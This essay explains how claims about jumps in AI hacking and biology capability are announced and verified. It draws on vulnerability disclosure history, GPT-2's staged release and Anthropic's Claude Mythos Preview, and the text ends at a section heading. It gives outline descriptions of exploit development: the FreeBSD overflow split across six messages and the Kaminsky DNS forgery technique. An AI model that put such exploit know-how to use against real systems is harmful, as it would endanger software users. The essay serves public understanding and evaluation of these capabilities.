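# How new AI hacking and biology capabilities are announced, and how the public can check them

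## What a capability jump is, and how a claim about one goes wrong

AI developers, outside researchers and governments sometimes announce that an AI system has become much better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a pathogen. The public usually hears the conclusion long before it can see the evidence. In a much-discussed case on 7 April 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. Anthropic wrote in the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills".

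To check that sentence, a reader would need to know which skill improved, since "these" skills meant both finding flaws in software and working out how to use them. The reader would also need to know what the new model was compared with. For hacking, the announcement gave test scores only for the new model and Anthropic's previous best, Claude Opus 4.6, which left out rival companies' models and the pace of the field as a whole. Cost and test conditions matter too, and Anthropic's researchers gave some detail on these in a technical post the same day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run that found one notable flaw cost under $50, but that the whole search took a thousand runs and nearly $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A footnote adds that the count of working attacks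 on the Firefox browser came from a test copy without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such attacks.

### Jumps and steady progress

A capability jump is a result clearly ahead of the earlier trend. A result on the trend is steady progress, even if the trend is steep.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of the history of technology by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years early a result arrived. Suppose a quantity had been growing by two units a year, then rose from 600 to 800 in five years. That rise would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, so the result came 95 years early. AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more. Months are a more sensible unit for AI. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of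 the trend on hacking tests, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

Steady progress can still be startling. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Doubling every eight months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and doubling every 4.7 months means about 5.9 times. A model that exactly matched the second estimate would handle tasks almost six times as long as the best model of a year before. Its maker could honestly call that remarkable, but it would be a continuation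 of the trend rather than a jump.

Whether a result counts as a jump also depends on which curve someone fits to the earlier results. AI Impacts found eleven jumps of more than ten years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's first-rate warships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed straight-line or exponential growth. It found none when it assumed a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. AISI had a similar problem in 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each beat both of its trend lines, and the institute could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Only results from later models can settle that, so any claim of a jump is somewhat provisional on the day it is announced.

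### Finding a flaw and developing an exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are separate skills.

A case from Carlini and colleagues involved both finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it. Part of FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, copied data from incoming messages into a space with room for 96 bytes, but its only length check allowed up to 400. Finding the flaw meant noticing that mismatch, which people had missed for 17 years. The flaw let an attacker write 304 bytes where they did not belong, but that alone might only crash the machine. Developing the exploit meant arranging the bytes so that the computer would carry out a series of actions chosen by the attacker. The series needed more than 1,000 bytes and only 200 were usable, so Mythos Preview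 split it across six messages and gained full control of the server.

A model can be good at finding software flaws but bad at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 found many flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Its successor, Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits, but even it could not exploit a flaw it found in a program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared servers.

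The two skills are easy to confuse because a demonstration of a flaw looks like an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a "proof of concept" shows only that a bug is reachable, and an attacker may still be unable to do any harm with it. In their test of 41 old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, every model could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards an exploit.

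### The terms that claims rely on

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about. The FreeBSD flaw was one until Anthropic reported it. It is now listed as CVE-2026-4747 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws, where outsiders can look it up.

An indicator of compromise is a technical trace that others can use to recognise the same attack, such as the network address of a server the attackers control. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), a document from the internet's main standards body, notes that defenders often rely on such traces to identify and block malicious activity. If a company reports an attack by AI agents and publishes the attackers' addresses, other firms can search their own records for them.

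In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A simple task might put the flag behind a website's faulty login page. A cyber range is a whole simulated network. The best-known example is The Last Ones, which AISI built. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected company database, which takes 32 steps, including scouting, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the range.

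A saturated benchmark is a test on which scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates strong systems. If five models score between 97 and 99 per cent, the ranking may be luck. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models, divided by the margin of error (strictly, the standard error) of that gap. If those models score 95 and 92 per cent on a 400-question test, the formula gives a margin of about 7.8 points, so R is 0.39 and S is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. By this measure, nearly half of 60 widely used language-model tests were saturated.

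That proportion depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large tests from dominating, the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so 400 questions count as 20. If all 400 were counted, S in the example would drop to 0.05, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues checked the effect of this choice and found that the ranking of the tests stayed much the same, but only 18 per cent of the tests kept their label. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) relays a blunter criticism of hacking tests from David Slater, co-founder of a firm that uses AI to probe clients' defences. His team had dismissed the public tests as "totally saturated" by late 2025.

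Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Measuring it requires two groups, one with the AI system and one without. If 40 per cent of novices succeed with the model and 25 per cent succeed with a search engine, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This suggests uplift, but without a comparison group there is no way to tell how much.

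### Hype and understatement

A claim is hype if it is larger, broader or more certain than its evidence supports, and understatement if it is smaller, narrower or more reassuring. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022), the philosopher Kristen Intemann reserves "hype" for exaggerated benefits and uses "alarmism" for exaggerated risks. The two are hard to separate for hacking ability, because a warning about a model's power also advertises it, so "hype" here covers both. As Intemann also points out, people can exaggerate without saying anything false, by leaving out the fact that would have put the rest in proportion.

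A claim can go wrong in four respects, and in each of them it can go wrong in either direction.

| Respect | Hype | Understatement |
|---|---|---|
| Size: how far ability moved | Calling a gain that the trend predicted a leap | Reading equal scores on a saturated test as "no change" |
| Scope: which skills, targets and settings | Reporting success on an undefended network as the ability to break into any company | Taking failure on one test network as inability against a whole industry |
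| Certainty: how well the evidence supports it | Presenting an estimate from a sample as a confirmed count | Treating proof that nobody has published as proof that nobody has |
| Consequence: what will happen as a result | Treating a working exploit as a disaster on its way | Treating a few quiet months as evidence of safety |

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview are a real case of the undefended network. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Thomas Friedman of the *New York Times* went much further, warning that wide release of the model would give every criminal "the ability to hack any major infrastructure system". In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer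 scientist Cal Newport quotes that line as an example of needless alarm, and he is right that it claims a wider scope than AISI's results support.

Newport then errs the other way on size. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 83.1, and Newport read the difference as "solid incremental progress". But the share of failures had halved, and Epoch AI suspects that faulty questions leave the test essentially saturated at about that level. Epoch AI also uses a later, corrected score of 74 for the older model, which makes the gap in points smaller still. Neither gap says much about the size of the advance, because a test this close to its ceiling has little room to show one. The same trap caught people who saw GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview on several hacking tests and concluded that the two were equally able. Many of those tests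 were nearly saturated, and harder ones later separated the models. (Some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.)

Even a careful author can state a claim with more certainty in one document than in another. Anthropic's announcement put the number of high-severity vulnerabilities found at "thousands", without saying that this was an estimate. In the technical post, its researchers wrote that they could not be certain how severe most of them were. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. The figure of "thousands" is a reasonable estimate that assumes the remaining reports would turn out similarly.

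How much evidence a warning needs is partly a question of values. Intemann discusses Patricia Hunt, a biologist who noticed in the late 1990s that a chemical in plastics was damaging the eggs of laboratory mice, and who warned the public while there was still little evidence about humans. Industry called her an alarmist. Intemann argues that limited evidence can be enough to justify a warning when babies may be harmed. That seems reasonable whatever one's politics, but it only concerns when to warn. Someone who warns early still has a duty to say that the data come from mice.

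### When the proof is itself dangerous

The usual way to correct both errors is to publish the evidence so that others can check it. For hacking and biology capabilities, that evidence is the flaw, the exploit or the laboratory protocol, and anyone who can check it can also use it. Stronger evidence tends to be more useful to attackers. A complete exploit is strong proof, but attackers can use it as a weapon. A bare assertion helps them little, but it also gives readers little reason to believe the claim.

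In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. He separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to create the risk. Sometimes just showing that something is possible helps an adversary repeat it. Withholding an exploit therefore removes only part of the risk, because attackers who hear that a model has found flaws in every major browser already learn that the search is worth paying for.

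Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99 per cent of the flaws they had found because software makers had not yet fixed them, and they admitted that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify". They promised to release the documents behind certain claims within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Fixing a software flaw removes most of the danger of publishing its details, though machines that are never updated stay exposed. Biology has no comparable release date, because human bodies can't be patched like software and a protocol that is dangerous today may be just as dangerous in ten years. While a company withholds its proof, even for good reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether that proof exists.

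Five groups deal with this conflict in different ways. Security researchers publish their proof after the software's maker has had a chance to fix the flaw. AI laboratories warn early, but withhold details and restrict access to the model. Biology researchers publish the finding and restrict access to the method. Governments warn on their own authority. Sceptics treat an unproved claim as marketing, and Newport would "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say until someone independent has verified it. The groups disagree about how large the April 2026 jump in hacking capability was, whether a higher score on a biology test means more danger, and how vague claims and false alarms affect public trust. Those disagreements stem from two practical ones, about how much anyone can prove without revealing the secret and about what evidence someone making a claim should have to provide, and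 to whom.

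## Security researchers: publish proof once the flaw can be fixed

Security researchers had to handle proof that was dangerous to publish long before AI companies did. Most now practise coordinated disclosure: they tell the software's maker privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish the proof.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, typically begins by sending the maker a detailed technical description of the flaw and the date on which the team will publish it (Project Zero, 2019). The maker checks the report, writes a patch (a correction to the software) and releases it to users. It usually adds an advisory, a public notice of the affected products and the remedy, and a CVE number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Finally, the team makes its own report public, often with code that triggers the flaw. If a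 maker refuses to fix the bug, Project Zero publishes immediately and treats it as an ordinary bug, which needs no secrecy.

Once the report is published, anyone with the old version of the software can run the code in the report and check whether it does what the researcher said.

When a flaw affects many makers' products, a researcher can report it to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports on to the companies concerned. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC also posts the maker's statement, even if the maker disputes the centre's assessment.

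### Why deadlines became the compromise

Some researchers preferred full disclosure, which means publishing every detail at once, whether or not a fix exists. *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2007), defended it on economic grounds. A flaw mostly hurts the software's users, so the maker has little reason to pay for a fix until the flaw becomes an embarrassment. Schneier recalled that companies used to ignore private reports and sometimes threatened the researchers with legal action. When researchers announced a flaw without the details, companies called it "theoretical", and they fixed it only once the complete details were published. He accepted that giving the maker a head start was a good idea, but thought it worked only because the maker knew that publication would follow.

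Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued the opposite in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He was writing after a year of destructive computer worms, programs that spread by themselves between machines. Every worm he listed used a flaw for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some copied the published code and file names. Culp also denied that administrators needed those instructions, since they can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

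Culp has good evidence that publishing exploits does harm, since the copied file names are hard to explain any other way. His evidence is weaker against Schneier's main point, that makers write patches because of public pressure. The makers had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them, so the worms spread. That doesn't show that the makers would have written the patches without public pressure.

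Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to measure how much disclosure pushes companies to patch. They found that disclosure made companies 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. However, anyone who reads the details can use them to attack until the patch arrives.

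Google's researchers had also let makers set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. A deadline keeps the threat of publication that Schneier wanted and still gives the maker the head start that Culp wanted. It also seems to work. By Project Zero's count, makers fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 flaws reported between February 2015 and July 2025 within 90 days, and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published only 60 without a patch. Part of this success may come from delaying other fixes, though, because some companies handle Project Zero's reports before those that carry no deadline.

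### The deadlines in practice

*New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) gives software makers 45 days before CERT/CC publishes a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. It considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet. It refuses to keep flaws secret indefinitely, because researchers who see no responsible way to publish often release the details themselves to force the maker to act.

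From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero gave makers 90 days to produce a patch. If they met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing, so that users had time to install the patch. For flaws that attackers are already using, Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows only seven days. The team can also wait longer when early publication would cause very wide harm, and it has done so five times in 12 years. In the best-known case, it waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, a family of processor flaws.

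Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it (Willis, 2025). The team publishes the maker, the product, the report date and the deadline, but nothing that would help an attacker find the flaw. The main purpose was to alert companies that build their products on other companies' chips or code, since they have to pass the patch on to users. For example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a flaw in part of Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

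### Dan Kaminsky and the DNS flaw of 2008

A researcher who makes a public claim before releasing the details is asking for trust. In 2008, the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky asked for a great deal of trust when he announced a flaw he had found in the domain name system (DNS), which turns a website's name into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it.

MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes how the attack worked. When a server looked up an address, it accepted the first reply that carried the right transaction number, one of about 65,000. An attacker could send forged replies, trying to guess the number before the genuine reply arrived. If the guesses failed, the server stored the genuine answer, sometimes for days, so the attacker rarely got another try. Kaminsky got around this by making the server look up addresses that didn't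 exist, such as 1.google.com, then 2.google.com. The server had no stored answer for any of them, so each lookup gave the attacker another try, and one successful forgery could redirect traffic for all of google.com. His test attacks took as little as ten seconds.

The flaw lay in the design of DNS, so many companies had to patch at once. They met secretly at Microsoft's headquarters in March and chose a patch that raised the number of guesses an attacker needed from tens of thousands to billions, without revealing how the attack worked. On 8 July they all released it. Kaminsky announced the patch, withheld the details and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for 30 days. He planned to explain everything on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference.

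Several experts suspected a publicity stunt. Thomas Ptacek, of the firm Matasano Security, publicly doubted that there was "any meat" to the announcement. Dino Dai Zovi, another researcher, thought that so much attention with so few details suggested a vested interest. Administrators complained that the patch interfered with some company firewalls, and that they couldn't judge whether it was worth the disruption because nobody would describe the danger.

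Kaminsky then explained the flaw to Ptacek and Dai Zovi on a conference call. By 10 July Ptacek had written "Dan Was Right. I Was Wrong" in a post that the blog Financial Cryptography quoted in *DNS rebinding attack/patch* (2008). His endorsement probably counted for more than one from Kaminsky's partners, because he had just publicly doubted the claim.

But each person briefed in private is another person who can leak the flaw. The German researcher Halvar Flake, working from a few basic texts, published a guess at what it was. A full explanation then appeared on the website of Matasano, Ptacek's firm, about two weeks after the patch and two weeks before the planned talk. Matasano soon removed it, but copies had already spread. Within days a public toolkit included working attack code, and soon afterwards attackers used the flaw against AT&T's servers.

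Ptacek apologised, but Flake did not. *Major DNS flaw revealed* (Nichols, 2008) quotes his argument that the secrecy gave nobody extra time, only "a warm and fuzzy feeling", since criminals could work out the flaw as well. By the day of the talk, internet providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers, and 70 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had patched. These figures don't refute Flake, because they date from after the leak, and nobody can tell how much of the patching was due to the weeks of secrecy and how much to the alarm over the leak.

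Hours after the talk, a group of researchers gave Kaminsky an award for the "most overhyped bug". By then the complaint was about the publicity, and Dai Zovi, who presented the award, had known for weeks that the flaw was real and serious.

### CTS Labs and AMD in 2018

CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli security firm, also asked people to believe it without technical proof, but it hadn't given the chip company AMD time to prepare. It told AMD about 13 flaws in AMD's products on 12 March 2018 and announced them on a polished website less than 24 hours later.

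CTS had paid the American firm Trail of Bits to test its findings, and Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that the attack code worked. In *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs*, an interview with the technology journalist Ian Cutress (2018), CTS's chief executive said that its instructions were so detailed that Trail of Bits reproduced every result without talking to CTS. Trail of Bits had advised CTS to report the flaws through a coordinator, but CTS went public a day after telling AMD.

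Many people doubted that the flaws existed. CTS had no public record of earlier finds, and its report disclosed a financial interest. Within hours Viceroy Research, a firm known for betting on falling share prices, published an "obituary" for AMD, but AMD's share price barely moved. Viceroy denied any link with CTS, but SecurityWeek's *AMD Chip Flaws Confirmed by More Researchers* reports that many people assumed the two were working together.

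Doubts about whether the flaws were real lasted about a week. The security firm Check Point, which took no payment, confirmed two of the flaws but called the short notice "very irresponsible". AMD confirmed the flaws on 20 March, in a statement that Cutress (2018) reprinted in *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits*.

CTS was right that the flaws existed, but it exaggerated their consequences. Its chief executive had defended describing them as probably "as bad as it gets in the world of security". An attacker needed administrator access to exploit any of them, and that access already gives control of the machine. The flaws could, however, let the attacker hide in the hardware even after the owner reinstalled everything. Trail of Bits saw no immediate risk for most users. AMD promised patches within weeks, which CTS called "drastically optimistic".

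The company's technical chief, Ilia Luk-Zilberman, made a serious case for the short notice in *Response to the amdflaws publication*. Under the usual practice, he wrote, the maker decides whether customers hear about a risk during the waiting period. If the maker misses the deadline, the researcher publishes a way to attack customers who did nothing wrong. Luk-Zilberman would instead tell the public on the first day that flaws exist and what harm they could do, and never publish the details of an unfixed flaw. He conceded that this gives people little reason to believe the claim, and that CTS was facing such disbelief. In hindsight, he wrote, he would have had five outside parties check the findings.

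More checkers might have settled sooner whether the flaws existed, but they would hardly have helped the claim that the flaws were severe, which the first checker had already failed to support. Project Zero's early announcements resemble Luk-Zilberman's proposal, but they are much easier to believe because the team claims only that it has reported a flaw in a named product, and each time it gives a date for publishing the proof.

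### AI systems join in, and the deadlines shrink

Google has applied the same norm to flaws found by Big Sleep, a joint AI project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in the database program SQLite, and that the developers had already fixed it. Willis added Big Sleep to the 2025 trial of early announcements, and its reports have their own public tracker. The claim in such an announcement is small but well supported, since outsiders can examine the named flaw and the patch. They learn less about the system's general ability, because a successful find doesn't show how many searches failed.

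In 2026, researchers began finding more flaws than the procedure could handle. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. Anthropic had a larger backlog. By 22 May it had "disclosed" 1,596 flaws in open-source projects and knew that 97 of them had patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) points out that "disclosed" here means reported to the people who maintain the software, not made public.

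Those 1,596 reports came from 23,019 candidates in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Garrity calculated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that working through all of them at the same pace would take about 2.4 years, though many may not be real flaws. Human checking was the bottleneck. Ten reports had already passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication, and another 168 would reach it within a month. Several patches were older than Anthropic's reports, which suggests that someone else had found those flaws first.

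When two friendly teams find the same flaw, attackers may have found it too, which weakens the case for waiting to publish. Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw hardly helped attackers, because turning a report into a working attack took so much skill. AI has weakened that argument. Silvanovich now thinks it reasonable to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they see the patch. Users therefore gain little from 30 days of secrecy after a patch comes out.

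On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its old rule with a single deadline, which it will shorten in stages. The table shows the day the details become public, ignoring exceptions.

| Rule | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 80 | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 110 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
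| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

For a company that patches quickly, flaws at first stay secret for longer than before. By 2028, a company that needs 80 days to patch will leave its users exposed for 50 days. The companies that Project Zero consulted also worried that makers might fix a flaw with a deadline before a worse flaw that has none, or might stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline. The team chose to shorten the period gradually for these reasons.

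Three days later Anthropic announced shorter deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest from January 2027, with more time for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. Project Zero objects to deadlines based on severity because a flaw's severity doesn't change the chance that an attacker will find it. That is true, but severity does change how much harm an attacker can do, so a shorter deadline for worse flaws seems defensible if the ratings are reliable.

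Anthropic also acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the old 90-day limit without publication, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The extension is considerate towards overworked volunteers, but it also delays some of the evidence about what Anthropic's models can find.

### How a capability differs from a flaw

Once a software flaw is fixed, proof of it is reasonably safe to publish. But nobody can patch a model's general ability to find flaws. Its developer can restrict access or train the model to refuse, but other companies' models soon acquire the same ability. One reason Anthropic gave for its shorter deadlines is that if one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too.

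A claim about an AI capability also lacks confirmation from anyone with a reason to deny it. AMD had good reason to deny CTS's claims, so its confirmation was stronger evidence than confirmation from a reviewer CTS had paid. When a company announces that its own model has become dangerous, it is both the researcher and the maker. Rivals might want to prove it wrong, but they can't see the evidence.

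Each patch is good evidence that a flaw was real, but even a long list of confirmed flaws doesn't show that a new model is much better at finding them than the last one. To show that, the company would also have to reveal how many reports were false alarms, how much people helped the model, and what the older model found with the same budget.

A laboratory can't promise to fix an ability, but it can still set a deadline for publishing its evidence, as Anthropic did for some of its claims about Mythos Preview. The case for a deadline grows stronger as the ability spreads, because secrecy protects less once rival models can find the same flaws. A laboratory can just as easily keep a public list of its claims, as Project Zero does with its reports. If it lists claims when it makes them, it can't quietly drop the ones that fail.

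Trail of Bits could repeat CTS's attacks because it had the code and anyone could buy the chips. Repeating a search by a restricted model is harder. An outsider would need access to the model, the original instructions and enough money for perhaps a thousand runs. Results also vary from run to run, so a few failed attempts would prove little.

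## AI laboratories: warn early, withhold details, restrict access

AI laboratories have no patch to wait for before they announce a dangerous ability, so some warn the public early, withhold the details and let only selected people use the model. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, drew wide attention to this approach in 2019 with a model that wrote text.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a paper and a much smaller version instead, and called this an "experiment in responsible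 disclosure".

OpenAI gave good evidence of what GPT-2 could do. It published samples and test scores, and admitted that the model sometimes described fires burning under water and wrote reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar topics. It gave little evidence of the danger beyond a short list of possible misuses. It also said that it was not sure it was right to withhold the full model, and that some other researchers could rebuild it.

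Many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a deliberate attempt to create hype, and complained that they couldn't check the results without it. People who worked on AI policy mostly praised OpenAI for starting a discussion about how to publish risky research, even though they didn't think GPT-2 was especially risky. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described both reactions and thought the discussion was a step in the right direction.

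The digital-rights group EFF objected to OpenAI's use of the term "responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, depends on a maker who can fix the flaw. No maker can fix society's weakness for fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model. EFF also complained that a few journalists had tried the full model while academics could not. The headlines that followed included "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

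In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2019) estimated that if OpenAI withheld GPT-2, another organisation would need at least a couple of months and about $100,000 to rebuild it. The delay would give people time to prepare. The cost would stop small organisations but not foreign governments, and he thought a disinformation campaign by a foreign government was the most likely serious misuse. He could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

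OpenAI soon turned its refusal into a staged release. The version it published in February was 8 per cent of the full model's size. It followed this with a version about a quarter of the full size in May, one half the size in August and the whole model in November. By August it knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. One independent researcher planned to publish his copy against OpenAI's wishes, but changed his mind after talking to the company. Vanya Cohen, who made an open version, argued that secrecy mainly hindered defenders, because such models were the best available tools for detecting their own fake text. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes both Cohen and Oren Etzioni, the head of another laboratory that had staged a release. Etzioni liked the gradual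 process but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The release seemed to add little risk, because people in a Cornell University survey had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public. But extremism researchers had shown that groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI conceded that it couldn't know of every threat.

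OpenAI had been right about the model's ability, since readers found its text convincing, but the harm it feared had not appeared. The lack of misuse can't show whether OpenAI had exaggerated the danger or delayed it, because for most of those nine months the public had only the smaller versions and a few copies.

### The Mythos leak

The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview by accident, on 26 March 2026. Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them, including a draft announcement of the model. The draft described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Anthropic blamed human error and told Fortune (2026) that the files were early drafts, but it confirmed that the model existed and called it a step change.

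The draft already included a plan to give defenders early access, so the plan predates the press coverage. The draft also described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic therefore had both practical and safety reasons to restrict access, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

### What Anthropic claimed and what it showed

In its official announcement on 7 April, Anthropic left out the draft's claim to be far ahead of every rival in hacking. It claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also said that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance.

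The announcement gave three examples, each of which looks more modest in the technical post by Carlini and colleagues. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash a machine remotely, but not to take control. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw, but Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. In the third example, the model combined several Linux flaws to give full control of a machine to someone who already had an ordinary user account on it. The model also found Linux flaws that outsiders could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them.

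Anthropic withheld almost everything else because nearly all the flaws were still unpatched. This included all the browser exploits, even the one behind the post's most alarming claim, that a web page could give an attacker control over the core of a visitor's operating system. For that exploit, which the model developed with human help, the post gives only a hash commitment, a fingerprint of the hidden document that lets readers check it later. To show similar skill safely, Carlini and colleagues published two complete exploits for Linux flaws that other people had found and that developers had patched more than a year earlier.

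Carlini and colleagues say the exploits they could discuss were the simplest ones, so readers were seeing less than the model could do. This may be true of the exploits, but the published flaws might be worse than the typical hidden one, because Anthropic sent the most severe flaws for checking and reporting first.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long report on the model's abilities and safeguards, contains more caveats. Almost every successful run in the Firefox test relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 working exploits were mostly repeated solutions to a few problems. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In tests by outside groups, it failed on a simulated industrial control network and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

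These caveats don't refute the claim of a large advance, but they appear in a system card of more than 200 pages, which few people read. Most readers saw only the announcement, which mentioned that millions of automated tests had missed the flaw in FFmpeg but not the doubts about whether the flaw could be exploited.

The system card also mentions in a footnote that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the restriction. Anthropic used its own judgement, so outsiders had no published threshold to check the decision against.

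### Who got access, and what Anthropic promised

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for security work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It monitored how partners used the model but did not block risky requests, because defenders often need to make them.

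Anthropic promised to publish a report within 90 days and to release the withheld documents whose hashes it had published. EFF's old objection is weaker here than it was for GPT-2, because each flaw is in software whose maker or maintainer can fix it, and because Anthropic set dates for publishing some of the proof, though not for releasing the model itself.

Some observers still saw a resemblance to 2019. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* acknowledged that Anthropic's caution might be justified, but said the launch had "elements of a publicity stunt". It argued that the company had little to lose by creating a buzz before selling the model, as long as the model outperformed its main competitors.

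Anthropic published its first report on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days. The report gave totals and a few examples. Anthropic explained that it couldn't describe most findings without endangering users, so publicly known flaws lag behind what the model can do. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier was glad that the project was finding flaws but called it a "fantastic PR move". He found something odd in the data, and he saw a big problem in Anthropic asking people to trust it without the details. Publishing the details would be risky, but outsiders can't check the totals without them.

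### The public release in June

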